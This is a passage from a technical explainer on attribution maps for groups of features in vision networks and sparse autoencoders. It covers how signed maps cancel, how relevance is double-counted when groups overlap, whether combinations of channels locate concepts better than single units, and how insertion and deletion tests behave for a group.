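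Multiplication can also combine two maps of the same target. Guided Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a detailed pixel map made with guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method. The pixel map shows details such as a cat's stripes but looks nearly the same whether the target is "tiger cat" or "boxer". The Grad-CAM map is too coarse to show the stripes but separates the cat from the dog, so the product shows the stripes and also separates the two animals.

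### Targets that are not sums

With a non-linear target, the group's map can differ from the sum even if nobody alters the members' maps. Suppose that A and B are linear functions of the pixels, and that the scores above come from integrated gradients with a baseline where both features are zero. The scores then add up to the activations, which are a = 2 and b = 1. Integrated gradients give these maps for three non-linear targets:

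| Target | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of a and b | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| a · b | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a² + b² | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The map for the maximum is A's map alone, because A is larger than B all the way from the baseline to the photograph. In an image where B is slightly larger, the whole map would be B's.

The gradient of the product is b∇a + a∇b, so each feature's map is weighted by the other feature's activation. This favours the weaker feature, B, and gives the top right the highest score. Explaining the product of two activations is therefore very different from multiplying two maps, which gave zero everywhere.

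The last target is the squared norm, or squared length, of the list of activations. Its gradient is 2a∇a + 2b∇b, so apart from the shared factor of 2, each feature's gradient is weighted by its activation. At the top right, A contributes 2 · (−1) and B contributes 1 · 2, which cancel.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, use a closely related target for networks whose outputs have no labels:

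g(x̃) = Σₖ zₖ(x) · zₖ(x̃)

Here x is the photograph and x̃ is the input that the attribution method varies. The weights zₖ(x) stay fixed, so this is a weighted sum of the features, and the group's map is again the sum of the members' maps, with the same weights. Features with zero activation on x have zero weight and drop out. If the method is complete, the scores add up to the squared norm of the activations, apart from a constant that depends on the baseline. If the target were a² + b² instead, the weights would change along the path of integrated gradients, so the map could differ from the fixed-weight map when the features are not linear.

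### When one feature dominates

If A's scores were ten times larger, the signed sum would be (28, −8, 0, 1), almost the same as A's map. With the squared norm, a feature whose activation and scores are both ten times larger counts a hundred times as much. This may be appropriate if the larger values matter more to the network, but they may also just reflect the arbitrary scale of a channel or SAE latent.

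Dividing each SAE latent by its average over many images, as suggested earlier, corrects for this and keeps the target the same in every photograph, whereas rescaling each map to its own maximum does not.

A feature can also dominate visually because its scores are concentrated in a small area. In the dog example from Achtibat and colleagues, the eye stood out more than the fur in the combined heatmap, although it contributed less to the answer. Suppose the fur's scores total 10 over 1,000 pixels and the eye's total 4 over 40 pixels. Each fur pixel then averages 0.01 and each eye pixel 0.1, so the eye is ten times brighter even though it contributes less than half as much. Printing each feature's total beside its map would show which one contributed more.

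### Cancellation

Cancellation is appropriate when the question is about the total. In our example, the top left raises the total of A and B by only 1. But *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) warns that cancellation can make an explanation misleading, and lists methods that handle positive and negative contributions separately.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one input and −2 from another, so its output is 1. The RevealCancel rule from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) averages each input's effect with and without the other. The positive input raises the output from 0 to 3 when added first and from 0 to 1 when added second, for an average of 2. The negative input changes nothing when added first and lowers the output from 3 to 1 when added second, for an average of −1. The basic LRP rule would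 give 3 and −2.

Separating positive and negative contributions during the backward pass doesn't prevent them from cancelling if the final map adds them together. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) describes this problem in class maps made with LRP-α₂β₁, a rule that separates contributions in this way. The same parts of an object received high positive and high negative relevance, most of which cancelled, leaving positive and negative pixels close together.

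Cancellation can also occur within the map of a single feature, where showing the members of a group separately won't reveal it. Hamblin and colleagues therefore make two maps for each feature. Let S꜀(p) be the activation of an earlier channel c at position p, multiplied by the feature's gradient with respect to it. The two maps are

φ⁺(p) = Σ꜀ ReLU(S꜀(p)) and φ⁻(p) = Σ꜀ ReLU(−S꜀(p))

and φ⁺ − φ⁻ is the usual signed map. They tried this on a curve detector in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. In some photographs, one curve excited the detector and a curve elsewhere inhibited it. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same position, where a signed map would show little. Their colour scale uses red for excitation, blue for inhibition and green for both.

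The same idea works for a group if we add up the members' positive and negative scores separately. The top left then has scores of 3 and 2, the top right 2 and 1, and the bottom right 1 and 0, so the three regions no longer look alike.

A green region may contain nothing that the feature represents. Hamblin and colleagues note that superposition could produce the same pattern. An unrelated object would excite the feature because their representations overlap, and negative weights would then remove the unwanted excitation.

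### Groups that overlap

Adding up contributions to the model's answer can also count something twice. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, divide the relevance in LRP among "walks", which are routes through the network that pass through one neuron in each layer. The relevance of a set of neurons is the total for all the walks through it. For two sets S and U in the same layer,

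R(S ∪ U) = R(S) + R(U) − R(S ∩ U)

In the Labrador example, ear and fur together contributed 3.1 to the answer, and snout and fur together contributed 2.9. Adding these gives 6.0, but that counts fur's 1.1 twice, so the three channels together contributed 4.9.

Two sets with no channel in common can still overlap if their channels are in different layers, because the same walk can pass through both. In the earlier example with two layers, the ear channel had a relevance of 2.0. The "brown" channel below it received 0.5 through ear and 1.0 through snout, for a total of 1.5. Adding 2.0 and 1.5 double-counts the 0.5 that passes through both ear and brown. Xiong and colleagues call this shared amount the joint relevance.

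One way to test joint relevance is to switch neurons off. If two sets of neurons work together, the drops in the class score from switching off each set separately should add up to more than the drop from switching off both, and the excess measures what they share. For pairs of channels in VGG-16, over 100 ImageNet photographs, this excess had a correlation of 0.53 with joint relevance and 0.0005 with the sum of the two channels' relevances. For clusters of positions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.33. The sum is therefore a poor guide to which channels work together, but it was never meant to isolate interactions, so its low correlation doesn't make it wrong for other purposes.

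### Four channels for buttons

The four button channels described earlier, filters 7, 94, 357 and 446 in a late layer of VGG-16, are a good example of what a combined map can hide. Achtibat and colleagues found them in a cluster based on the cosine similarity of the filters' feature maps, averaged over sample images, so somebody might reasonably merge all four into one "button" group. Filter by filter, their effects on the two classes were:

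| Filter | Main pattern | Effect on "remote control" | Effect on "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | For | Against |
| 94 | Round buttons | For | Against |
| 357 | Keyboard layout | Against | For |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly against |

Suppose that at one button on the remote control, the four filters contribute 1.2, 0.9, −1.8 and 0 to the correct class, which add up to 0.3. At a laptop key, they contribute −0.9, −0.8, 1.9 and −0.1, which add up to 0.1. Both combined maps would be faint at these points, although the network uses these filters to tell the two classes apart. Clipping negative contributions to zero before adding would give 2.1 and 1.9, which makes the button and the key look like strong evidence for both classes and hides the disagreement between the filters.

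A map of the group's total activation would also include filter 446, which hardly matters to either class. Achtibat and colleagues found that this filter is highly relevant to a third class, "typewriter keyboard".

This is one hand-picked case, so it doesn't show how often similar channels disagree. But disagreement is easy to measure for a particular group. In each region, the size of the signed sum divided by the sum of the absolute scores is 1 if all the members' scores have the same sign and close to 0 if they nearly cancel. In the example with A and B, the ratio is 0.2 at the top left, 0.33 at the top right and 1 at the bottom right. For the invented button on the remote control, it is 0.3/3.9, or about 0.08.

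Separate maps for the members are better when this ratio is low in regions where the members have large scores, when the members have very different scales, or when the reader wants to know which feature caused a region to light up. The maps should share one colour scale, as in the button heatmaps of Achtibat and colleagues, so that a weak member still looks weak.

In one late layer of VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found that it took an average of 58 of the 512 channels to account for 85% of the relevance supporting an answer, which is too many maps to compare by eye. But switching off the 14 most relevant channels lowered the model's output for that answer by 85%. One compromise for large groups would be to show separate maps for about a dozen leading channels and combine the rest into two maps, one for positive scores and one for negative.

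## Does a combination of features locate a concept better than the best single feature?

Choosing and mapping a group of features takes more work than choosing and mapping one, so the group should locate a concept more accurately to justify the effort. The usual test is to make one mask from the best single feature and another from a combination, then compare both with outlines people drew of the concept.

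In the Labrador example, a combination of channels locates the dog better than any single channel. With a cut-off of 3, the ear channel marks the ear, the snout channel marks the snout, and the fur channel marks the flank and the rug. The dog covers the ear, snout and flank. The best single channels, ear and snout, each have an IoU of 1/3 with the dog. Together, the three channels mark all four regions, and the IoU rises to 3/4. If we add a channel that fires only on woven fabric and give it a large negative weight, the combination no longer marks the rug and the IoU is 1.

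### Early tests on CNNs

The first two tests are old, and both mainly used AlexNet, a CNN that won a well-known image classification contest in 2012. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested whether AlexNet's channels detect object parts such as wheels and heads. They used 105 kinds of part and replaced the hand-drawn outlines of the parts with boxes.

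Each peak in a channel's feature map counted as one detection. A peak's receptive field is much larger than most parts, so a small linear model, fitted for each channel and part, turned the peak into a tighter box. A box was correct if its IoU with a real part was at least 0.4. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the parts and its strongest responses include few false alarms.

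To choose a combination for each part, they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random subsets of channels, mixes and alters the best ones, and repeats this for 100 rounds. These are the averages over all parts for AlexNet's fifth layer:

| Detector | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| All 256 channels | 9.2 |
| Channels with the best individual scores, as many as the search chose | 18.8 |
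| Best single channel | 19.0 |
| Combination found by the search | 24.2 |

The search chose about 19 channels per part. For aeroplane bodies, 49 channels raised the score from 29.3 to 46.3. For people's heads, a single channel scored 58.2 and the search found nothing better.

Pooling the best individual channels didn't help, because they tended to detect the same views of a part while each added its own false detections. More than half of the channels in the successful combinations were not among the best individual ones. Clustering groups channels that respond alike, so the channels in a cluster may add little to one another.

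The comparison favors combinations, though. The search can choose a single channel, so it should never do worse than the best channel on the images it searches. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues scored the subsets on those same images, so some of the gain is probably overfitting. Even with this advantage, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30. The combinations found more than half of the examples for 71 parts, which means many combinations found the part but also fired elsewhere.

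Fong and Vedaldi ran a stricter test in *Net2Vec*, with outlines instead of boxes and separate images for scoring. It covers the 682 concepts in their collection that have outlines. The mask for a single channel k marks the positions where its activation Aₖ(p) exceeds the usual 0.5% cut-off, Tₖ. The combined mask gives each channel a learned weight wₖ:

M(p) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(p) > Tₖ])

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The function σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the final mask keeps positions where M(p) is above 1/2. That happens exactly when the weighted sum is positive. The score is the set IoU, another name for the pooled IoU described earlier:

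IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the mask for image x, L(x) is the human outline, and the sums run over images that contain the concept, so a "dog" mask that also covers rugs in empty rooms does not have its score lowered for it.

Combinations of features scored higher on average than the best single feature. Fong and Vedaldi put the improvement at two to four times for networks trained with labels, and five to six times for networks trained without them, for example by tracking objects in video. They take the larger improvement as a sign that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more channels. Scores for colours improved by up to four times, which is surprising for such simple concepts.

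They also kept only the channels with the largest weights and trained new weights for those. In AlexNet's fifth layer, segmentation was best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. More channels made the masks for parts and materials worse, apparently because training became unstable.

The combination matched or beat the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer, but for only 75.7% in the fifth. Most of the concepts where it did worse either had 10 to 100 training images, so the weights overfitted, or were objects that filled less than 1% of the image.

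Scores for individual images may matter more to someone who wants a region in one particular photograph. The best single channel had an IoU of zero on many photographs that contained the concept, often because none of its activations passed the cut-off. For dogs and aeroplanes, the combined masks were still informative on most of the harder photographs.

### How much of the gain comes from fitting?

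The comparison in *Net2Vec* is uneven because it uses the outlines to fit 256 weights for the combined mask, but only to choose one of 256 channels for the single mask. Scoring on separate images guards against simple memorisation, and the decline after 8 channels for parts shows that extra weights don't automatically raise the score. But a flexible enough combination can still form a concept that the network itself never formed. One useful control would be to fit the same number of weights to an untrained network and see how much of the gain remains.

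The fixed cut-off also limits the single channel's IoU. Suppose a colour covers 10% of all the pixels in the collection. A channel that passes its cut-off at only 0.5% of positions can cover at most a twentieth of that area, so its IoU can't exceed 0.05, however well it detects the colour. Twenty channels that fire in different places could cover the whole area. This may partly explain why colours needed 128 channels. A fairer test would also fit the single channel's cut-off to each concept.

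Some evidence suggests that combinations help even when they aren't fitted to outlines. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) learns directions from unlabelled images. Its method looks for directions that sort image patches into clusters, with each patch in as few clusters as possible. It also uses the network's predictions, on the assumption that they should be uncertain when the evidence for every concept is ambiguous. The method uses outlines only afterwards, to name and score the directions.

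In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, 512 of these directions had a mean IoU of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for the 512 channels, though both values are low. Of the patches that a direction marked, 82% contained its concept, compared with 69% for a channel. Directions and channels found almost the same share of the concept's patches, at 21% and 20%. The improvement in this test therefore came from fewer false alarms rather than from marking a larger area.

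### Do sparse autoencoders change the answer?

If every SAE latent stood for exactly one concept and every concept had one latent, the best single latent would locate a concept as well as any combination. The evidence so far suggests that SAEs bring single units closer to this one-to-one match but don't fully achieve it.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested SPARC's two group targets, the sum of a class's latents and the dot product with a text, on photographs from COCO, a collection with outlined objects. They merged all the objects of one class into a single mask, left out small objects and used the class name as the text. Except for the detector DETR, each score below comes from an attribution map for the target in the first column:

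| Target | Model | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the class's latents | DINOv2 | 0.137 |
| Dot product of image and text latents | DINOv2 | 0.143 |
| Sum of the class's latents | CLIP | 0.131 |
| Dot product of image and text latents | CLIP | 0.138 |
| Similarity of image and text, without an SAE | CLIP | 0.157 |
| DETR, a trained object detector | DETR | 0.305 |

The comparison has no row for a single latent. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show single latents only in example heatmaps, such as the one for the cat, so we can't tell from their scores whether summing latents helped.

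Using the SAE did lower the score. CLIP's ordinary similarity is also a weighted sum, with the numbers in the image vector as features and the numbers in the text vector as weights. It uses every feature and scored 0.157, compared with 0.138 for the sparse version in the same model.

These numbers are not comparable with those from *Net2Vec*, whose masks show where channels fire. If a latent for "cat" depends mostly on the face, a correct attribution map would have a low IoU with an outline of the whole cat.

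Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested single latents in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on ImageNet photographs, then looked for the latent that best matched each class in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. Average precision, which needs no cut-off and is given here on a scale from 0 to 1, measured how well a latent's activation ranked patches of the class above other patches.

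| Source of the single feature | Mean average precision | Classes with a score of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| A variant of NMF | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Plain SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Best SAE variant | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The SAE has far more features to choose from than PCA, which makes a lucky match more likely. But k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst of all, so the number of candidates can't be the whole explanation. The k-means clusters were slightly purer than the plain SAE's latents when judged only on the 16 patches that matched each cluster best, but they missed most of the rest of the class.

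The best variant combines TopK with a "Matryoshka" SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activations from only its first few latents as well as from longer lists. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts, and is meant to stop the SAE from splitting a concept into many narrow latents. Replacing the plain SAE with a Matryoshka SAE, without TopK, raised the share of classes with a score of at least 0.3 from 26.4% to 40.5%. This is consistent with the idea that splitting had lowered the scores of single latents, but the number of active latents per patch also fell from 379 to 6.5, which may also have contributed to the improvement.

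Beattie and colleagues didn't test combinations of latents. Better SAEs leave less room for a combination to improve on the best single latent, but no single latent reached a score of 0.3 for 42% of the classes. The result also depends on the vision model. With Perception Encoder, only 9.2% of classes had a latent that reached 0.3.

Concepts in medical images can also need several latents. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026, *Med-SegLens*) trained SAEs on two networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They found several latents for each tumour category, such as edema, the swelling around a tumour. The latents differed in where in the brain they fired, how large an area they covered, and whether that area was compact or diffuse. As with Sharma's window latents, a map of one latent could miss edema of a different shape or in a different place. However, the number of latents per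 category depends partly on the size of the SAE, because larger SAEs split features more finely.

A direct test would compare the best single latent with a small fitted group of latents, using the same layer and outlines. The studies by Nasiri-Sarvi, Beattie and Ahmed each leave out one side of that comparison.

### One unit, several concepts

A single unit can also score low because it is polysemantic and the outline covers only one of its concepts. Fong and Vedaldi describe a channel in AlexNet that seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and its masks overlap with sheep, horses and cows. Testing it against "sheep" alone would count its correct responses to cows as errors.

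Compositional explanations deal with this by combining concepts instead of features. They extend *Network Dissection* by searching for a logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", whose region best matches the unit's mask. In our photograph, the fur channel marks the flank and the rug, so its IoU is 1/4 with "dog" and 1/2 with "rug". The formula "rug OR (dog AND NOT head)" gives an IoU of 1.

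Earlier versions needed photographs in which people had outlined every concept. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replace these outlines with masks from a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. They divide each unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and find a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

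For 512 units in a scene classifier, the mean IoU was 0.21 for the lowest activation range and 0.08 for the highest. With human outlines, the means were 0.22 and 0.07, so the generated masks worked about as well. The higher score for weak activations is misleading because the search often finds no real match there and returns a common concept such as "building" or "person".

The result for the strongest activations is more worrying for anyone who labels a region with a unit's name. On average, only 21% of the area where a unit fired strongly lay inside the regions named by its formula, and the unit fired strongly in only 14% of those regions. Some of the mismatch comes from words missing from the concept list. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which the original list lacked, so its formula consisted of terms like "trade name". Adding the missing words raised the IoU.

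Formulas can overfit, as fitted weights can. A search that allows up to three concepts can still return a formula with just one, so allowing more concepts cannot lower the best possible IoU on the images searched. A long formula with a slightly higher score may only reflect a chance pattern in those images.

### Reading a concept and using it

The main objection to learned combinations is that they show what somebody can read from a layer, whereas we often want to know what the model uses. Doumanoglou and colleagues explain the difference with two directions. The decoding direction w is the list of weights that reads the concept's strength from the activations. The encoding direction s is the change in the activations when the concept becomes stronger. For a single concept, they write the activations at one position as

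x = αs + βd

where α is the strength of the concept, and βd is unrelated variation. To read α, we need weights with w · s = 1 and w · d = 0.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1). A dog raises only the first channel, while bright light raises both. The activations are (α + β, β), and the weights w = (1, −1) recover α exactly by subtracting the second channel from the first. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel alone contains no information about dogs. A large learned weight therefore doesn't mean that a channel represents the concept.

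Locating a concept accurately doesn't mean that the model uses it either. If a later layer computes a class score from the second channel alone, a dog has no effect on the score, yet our weights still find every dog perfectly. If the score is instead half of the first channel, each unit of α raises it by 0.5. In general, each unit of α changes the score by the dot product of s with the weights of the class score, and we can't calculate that from w alone.

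The encoding direction can be estimated from data by measuring how each channel varies together with the value z = w · x:

s ≈ cov(x, z) / var(z)

If α and β are independent in the example, this gives the correct answer, (1, 0). When there are several concepts, Doumanoglou and colleagues use only patches that contain the concept, because mutually exclusive concepts would otherwise distort the estimate.

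They then tested influence by pushing the activations along each encoding direction and checking how consistently the class probabilities rose or fell. An influence of 0 means no consistent effect, and 1 means that the effect always has the same sign. For 512 directions in ResNet-18, the results were:

| Directions | Mean IoU | Mean influence |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Single channels | 0.07 | 0.69 |
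| Learned directions, first variant | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Learned directions, second variant | 0.11 | 0.61 |

The order by influence is the reverse of the order by IoU. Choosing directions because they match human outlines would therefore have favoured those with less average influence on the model. The learned directions may still matter to the model, because the average covers all classes. A direction for one specific object might strongly affect only a few classes, while a vague PCA direction affects many.

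The two directions can also be used together. In networks that average their last feature maps before classifying, Doumanoglou and colleagues multiply the concept's strength at each patch, relative to a baseline, by the effect of its encoding direction on the class score. The map shows where the concept raises the class score and where it lowers it. If the class score does not depend on the concept, the map is zero everywhere, even where the concept, such as a dog, is clearly visible.

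Intervening on the latents is a more direct way to answer the objection. Ahmed and colleagues applied a network trained on adult brain scans to scans of children, where it marked far too much tissue as edema. Suppressing the edema latents raised the Dice score for edema from 39.4% to 74.2%. This score is twice the overlap between the marked and correct areas, divided by the sum of those areas. A network trained on children's scans missed edema in adults, and amplifying its edema latents raised the score from 45.2% to 49.3%. They used the correct outlines to compare many strengths of intervention, so the improvements are probably larger than a hospital without those outlines could expect. But the changes in score still show that later layers use these latents.

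## Does the highlighted region really drive the features?

Suppressing the edema latents showed that later layers use them, but it didn't show what made them fire. To find out, we have to change the image, or at least the layers before the latents, and see whether the latents respond as the map predicts.

### Features that fire away from their evidence

The cause of a high value in a CNN's feature map must at least lie within the neuron's receptive field. Self-attention removes this limit in transformers, so a latent can have its highest value at a token over the floor even though its cause is elsewhere in the image.

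Han and colleagues looked for such cases in CLIP ViT-L/14, which divides each image into patches 14 pixels wide. They trained an SAE on each layer, using 500 million patches from ImageNet photographs. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), computes an attribution map for a single latent's activation. A latent they named "Despair" had its highest activation on a patch of background floor, but its attribution map highlighted spilled pills. They report that this latent fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

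CaFE works with any attribution method, and AttnLRP gave the best results. Relevance starts at the latent, passes through the SAE's encoder to the channels of one token, and continues through the transformer to the patches. The encoder computes a weighted sum, which basic LRP can divide into shares. Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, an attention weight and the content of another token. If the weight is 0.5 and the content is 8, the product is 4, and basic LRP has no rule for dividing the 4 between them. AttnLRP adds rules for these steps, so it can trace relevance through attention back to the patches.

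To check the maps, Han and colleagues ran an insertion test in which they started from a blank image, added patches in order of attribution, and measured how quickly the latent's activation returned. It returned much faster than when they added patches in order of the latent's activation in the feature map. AttnLRP also did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many partly covered images. Even for latents that activate in the same place as their evidence, the attribution order gave a modest improvement.

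Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the attribution map. They found few of these non-local latents before layer 9, and all the early cases were latents of the class token. The share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

That figure is rough. With only 100 latents, sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 22%. The first 100 may also be unusual, because these were Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents tend to be the most general. The count also relies on the attribution maps being correct, since a latent counts as non-local when its activation disagrees with its attribution map. Still, a feature map seems to be a reasonable guide to the evidence for most latents in this model, and a bad one for a minority that grows with depth.

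This problem is worse for groups of latents. If 14% of latents are non-local and we choose ten at random, the chance that at least one is non-local is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. Adding up their feature maps would then highlight places unrelated to why the group fired.

### From causal to attributional evidence

Kim and the same two colleagues extended the work in May 2026. They kept the acronym but changed what it stands for, from Causal Feature Explanation to Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. They now describe the map as showing "attributional evidence" instead of causes, treat the insertion test as a proxy for whether that evidence is sufficient, and write that they do not claim formal causal identification.

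The new wording is more accurate because an attribution map, which comes from a single unaltered photograph, is a prediction about what would happen if the pixels changed. The insertion test does change the pixels, but it tests the ranking of all the patches, not a particular claim such as "the pills cause this latent to fire". A better test of that claim for the "Despair" latent would be to insert the pills alone, the face alone and then both.

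The results for latents are much the same as before, with AttnLRP first, integrated gradients close behind, and the attribution order generally beating the activation order across layers. The new examples are more persuasive than the old ones. One latent in layer 22 fires at seemingly arbitrary places, but its maps highlight three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues conclude that it represents "three", which would be hard to guess from the patches where it fires. A latent of the class token draws on green areas throughout the image, and that token has no most active patch to look at.

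Kim and colleagues also tested how features in one layer drive features in a later one. They clustered the activations of ResNet-50 into concepts, ranked the concepts in an earlier layer by their attribution to one concept in a later layer, and then removed or restored them in that order. Across 100 photographs, the ranking from integrated gradients made the later concept's activation fall most steeply during removal and rise fastest during restoration. Restoring only the helpful concepts sometimes raised the activation above its normal level, because the concepts that inhibit it were still missing.

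The same researchers measured the fidelity of class maps by setting 200 random pixels to zero. Integrated gradients did badly on this test, with a slightly negative correlation on VGG-16. The two tests differ in the target, the layer and what they remove, so we can't assume that a method that finds the right causes among features will also find the right pixels.

### Changing the features and looking at the picture

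Location can also be right and still leave the meaning open, as with "fur" and "golden" on the same flank. *From Activation to Intervention*, published in November 2026, addresses this by editing a latent and turning the result back into a picture. Let z be the activation of the latent at a patch, w the latent's direction in the SAE's decoder and h the patch's token. The edited token is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

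γ scales the latent's contribution, so 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. The edit covers only the patches that hold 80% of the latent's total activation. A separate decoder, trained to rebuild images from patch tokens, then produces a picture from the edited tokens. The photographs that most activated one bird latent left it unclear whether the latent represented pale tails, prominent tails or birds in flight, but increasing the latent turned the tail white.

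*From Activation to Intervention* tests whether such edited pictures help GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, tell which of two similar photographs activates a latent more. For DINOv3 latents on bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time (chance is 50%) after seeing the photographs that most activated the latent, 73.0% when it also saw photographs that didn't activate it, and 74.8% when it saw the edited pictures as well. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, adding the edited pictures lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. The evaluator was a model, so these results aren't evidence that people would benefit.

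The experiment on class-token latents is closer to our question because it tests a group. The decoder can't use the class token, so the researchers trace a class-token latent back to latents of the patches. They multiply each patch latent's activation by the target's sensitivity to it, take absolute values and add up the results over the patches that matter most. They then steer the patch latents with the highest totals as a group. To check the attribution, they compared those latents with others:

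| Patch latents steered | Size of the edit | Change in the class-token latent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution | 396.4 | 7.70 |
| Random active latents | 92.8 | 0.23 |
| Lowest attribution | 35.3 | 0.01 |

The first edit was also about four times as large as the second, which explains some of the difference, but per unit of edit, the latents with the highest attribution still had roughly eight times the effect of the random ones. Both factors in the attribution matter. When the researchers ranked patch latents by sensitivity alone, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in the chosen patches, so steering them would have added things that weren't in the photograph.

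They also pushed the patch tokens directly along the gradient. At the larger of two strengths, this raised the class-token latent by 342.5 inside the network, but when they decoded the picture and fed it back in, the latent had fallen by 18.5. Steering 256 patch latents by the same total amount gave a smaller internal rise of 99.8, but 33.9 of it remained when they fed the decoded picture back in. A gradient can therefore point to a change that has a large effect inside the network but doesn't correspond to any change in an image.

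Control over the latents was far from exact. After decoding and re-encoding, single patch latents moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases and class-token latents in 87.0%. The errors may come from the SAE, the decoder or both. Because these edits change tokens, they can show which latents drive which others, but not which pixels drove the patch latents.

### Insertion and deletion for a group

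Insertion and deletion tests change the image's pixels and record a number at each step. When the test is of a group's map, that number should be the group's own target, such as the sum of its activations. The insertion tests by Han, Kim and Kwak recorded one latent at a time, and most other published tests record a class score.

The Labrador example shows why the target matters. In the map of the pixels that make the group fire, the snout, flank and rug contribute 5 each and the ear contributes 3, for a total of 18. Inserting the regions in that order restores 5, 10, 15 and then 18. If the score is the average fraction restored over the four steps, this map gets 0.67. The map of where the group fires puts the snout last and ties the other three regions. If the ear comes first among those three, this order restores 3, 8, 13 and then 18, and the map gets 0.58.

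Now suppose we test the group's map on the ear channel alone, which gets 2 from the snout and 2 from the ear. The map restores half of the ear channel's response at the first step and nothing more until the last, so it scores 0.63. A map made for the ear channel would put the ear and snout first and score 0.88. The group's map is still correct, but it scores lower here because it was made for the whole group.

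The curves can also go above the full response. Feature A from the earlier example had scores of 3 and −1 in two regions, so its activation was 2. Inserting the first region alone gives 3, or 150% of the full response. Stopping the test at 100% would hide the second region's inhibition.

A more serious problem is that the training images included nothing like a blank canvas with six patches on it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that a blanked patch can still influence the network through its shape and position. A black square on the Labrador's face has edges, and some channels detect edges, so the test measures the combined effect of removing the face and adding a square.

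Blurring, as in Group-CAM, avoids sharp edges but leaves colours and rough shapes, so it removes "golden" poorly. No filling is neutral for every feature. It helps to record the group's target on the empty canvas first, since a group that already responds to plain grey will give a misleading curve. It also helps to repeat the test with a blur and with patches from an unrelated photograph. If the attribution order beats the activation order with all three fillings, the choice of filling is probably not the reason.

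### When either region would be enough

Deletion can fail even if the removal is perfect. Suppose that two regions, such as the Labrador's two ears, each have a value of 5, and that the target is the larger of the two values, as it is whenever we reduce a channel's feature map to its maximum. If we delete either ear, the target is still 5, so deleting one region at a time suggests that neither matters, even though either ear alone produces the full response.

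The results depend on how the regions combine. In the table, each target equals 5 when both regions are present, and a deleted region has the value 0:

| Target | Delete one region | Insert one region alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of a and b | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Minimum of a and b | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average of a and b | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A map of Shapley values looks the same whether each of the two regions is enough on its own, both are needed (as Han and colleagues describe for the pills and the frown), or each contributes half. Using deletion and insertion together can distinguish these cases. A region is sufficient if inserting it alone restores the target, and necessary if deleting it removes the target.

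Gradients can also mislead when inputs are redundant. If the target is a maximum, the gradient credits only the larger value, as it did with features A and B, even if the ears' values are 5 and 4.9. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes a related case, in which a unit's output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for both. Removing either input alone would leave the output at 1, but removing both would lower it to 0.

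One remedy is to delete regions in pairs. Four regions form only 6 pairs, but an image with 14 × 14 patches has 19,110. It is more practical to delete all the patches that belong to one kind of evidence, such as every ear in the photograph, or to delete patches one after another in the order the map ranks them, without restoring any. A map that attributes the target entirely to one ear will do badly in this ordered test, because the second ear comes late in the order and the target stays at 5 until it is deleted.

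Redundancy is likely to be common in groups because people choose features that respond to related things, so several parts of the image will often excite the same group. Deleting one of those parts, such as one ear, lowers the sum of the group's activations but may not lower the maximum, which is a reason to prefer sums as the target when testing a region.

### Does the map depend on the features at all?

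A map might highlight a sensible region for the wrong reason. Photographs tend to have one main object with sharp outlines, so a method that only traced outlines would produce convincing maps for many groups of features. We should therefore also check that the map changes when we choose different features or change the network's weights.

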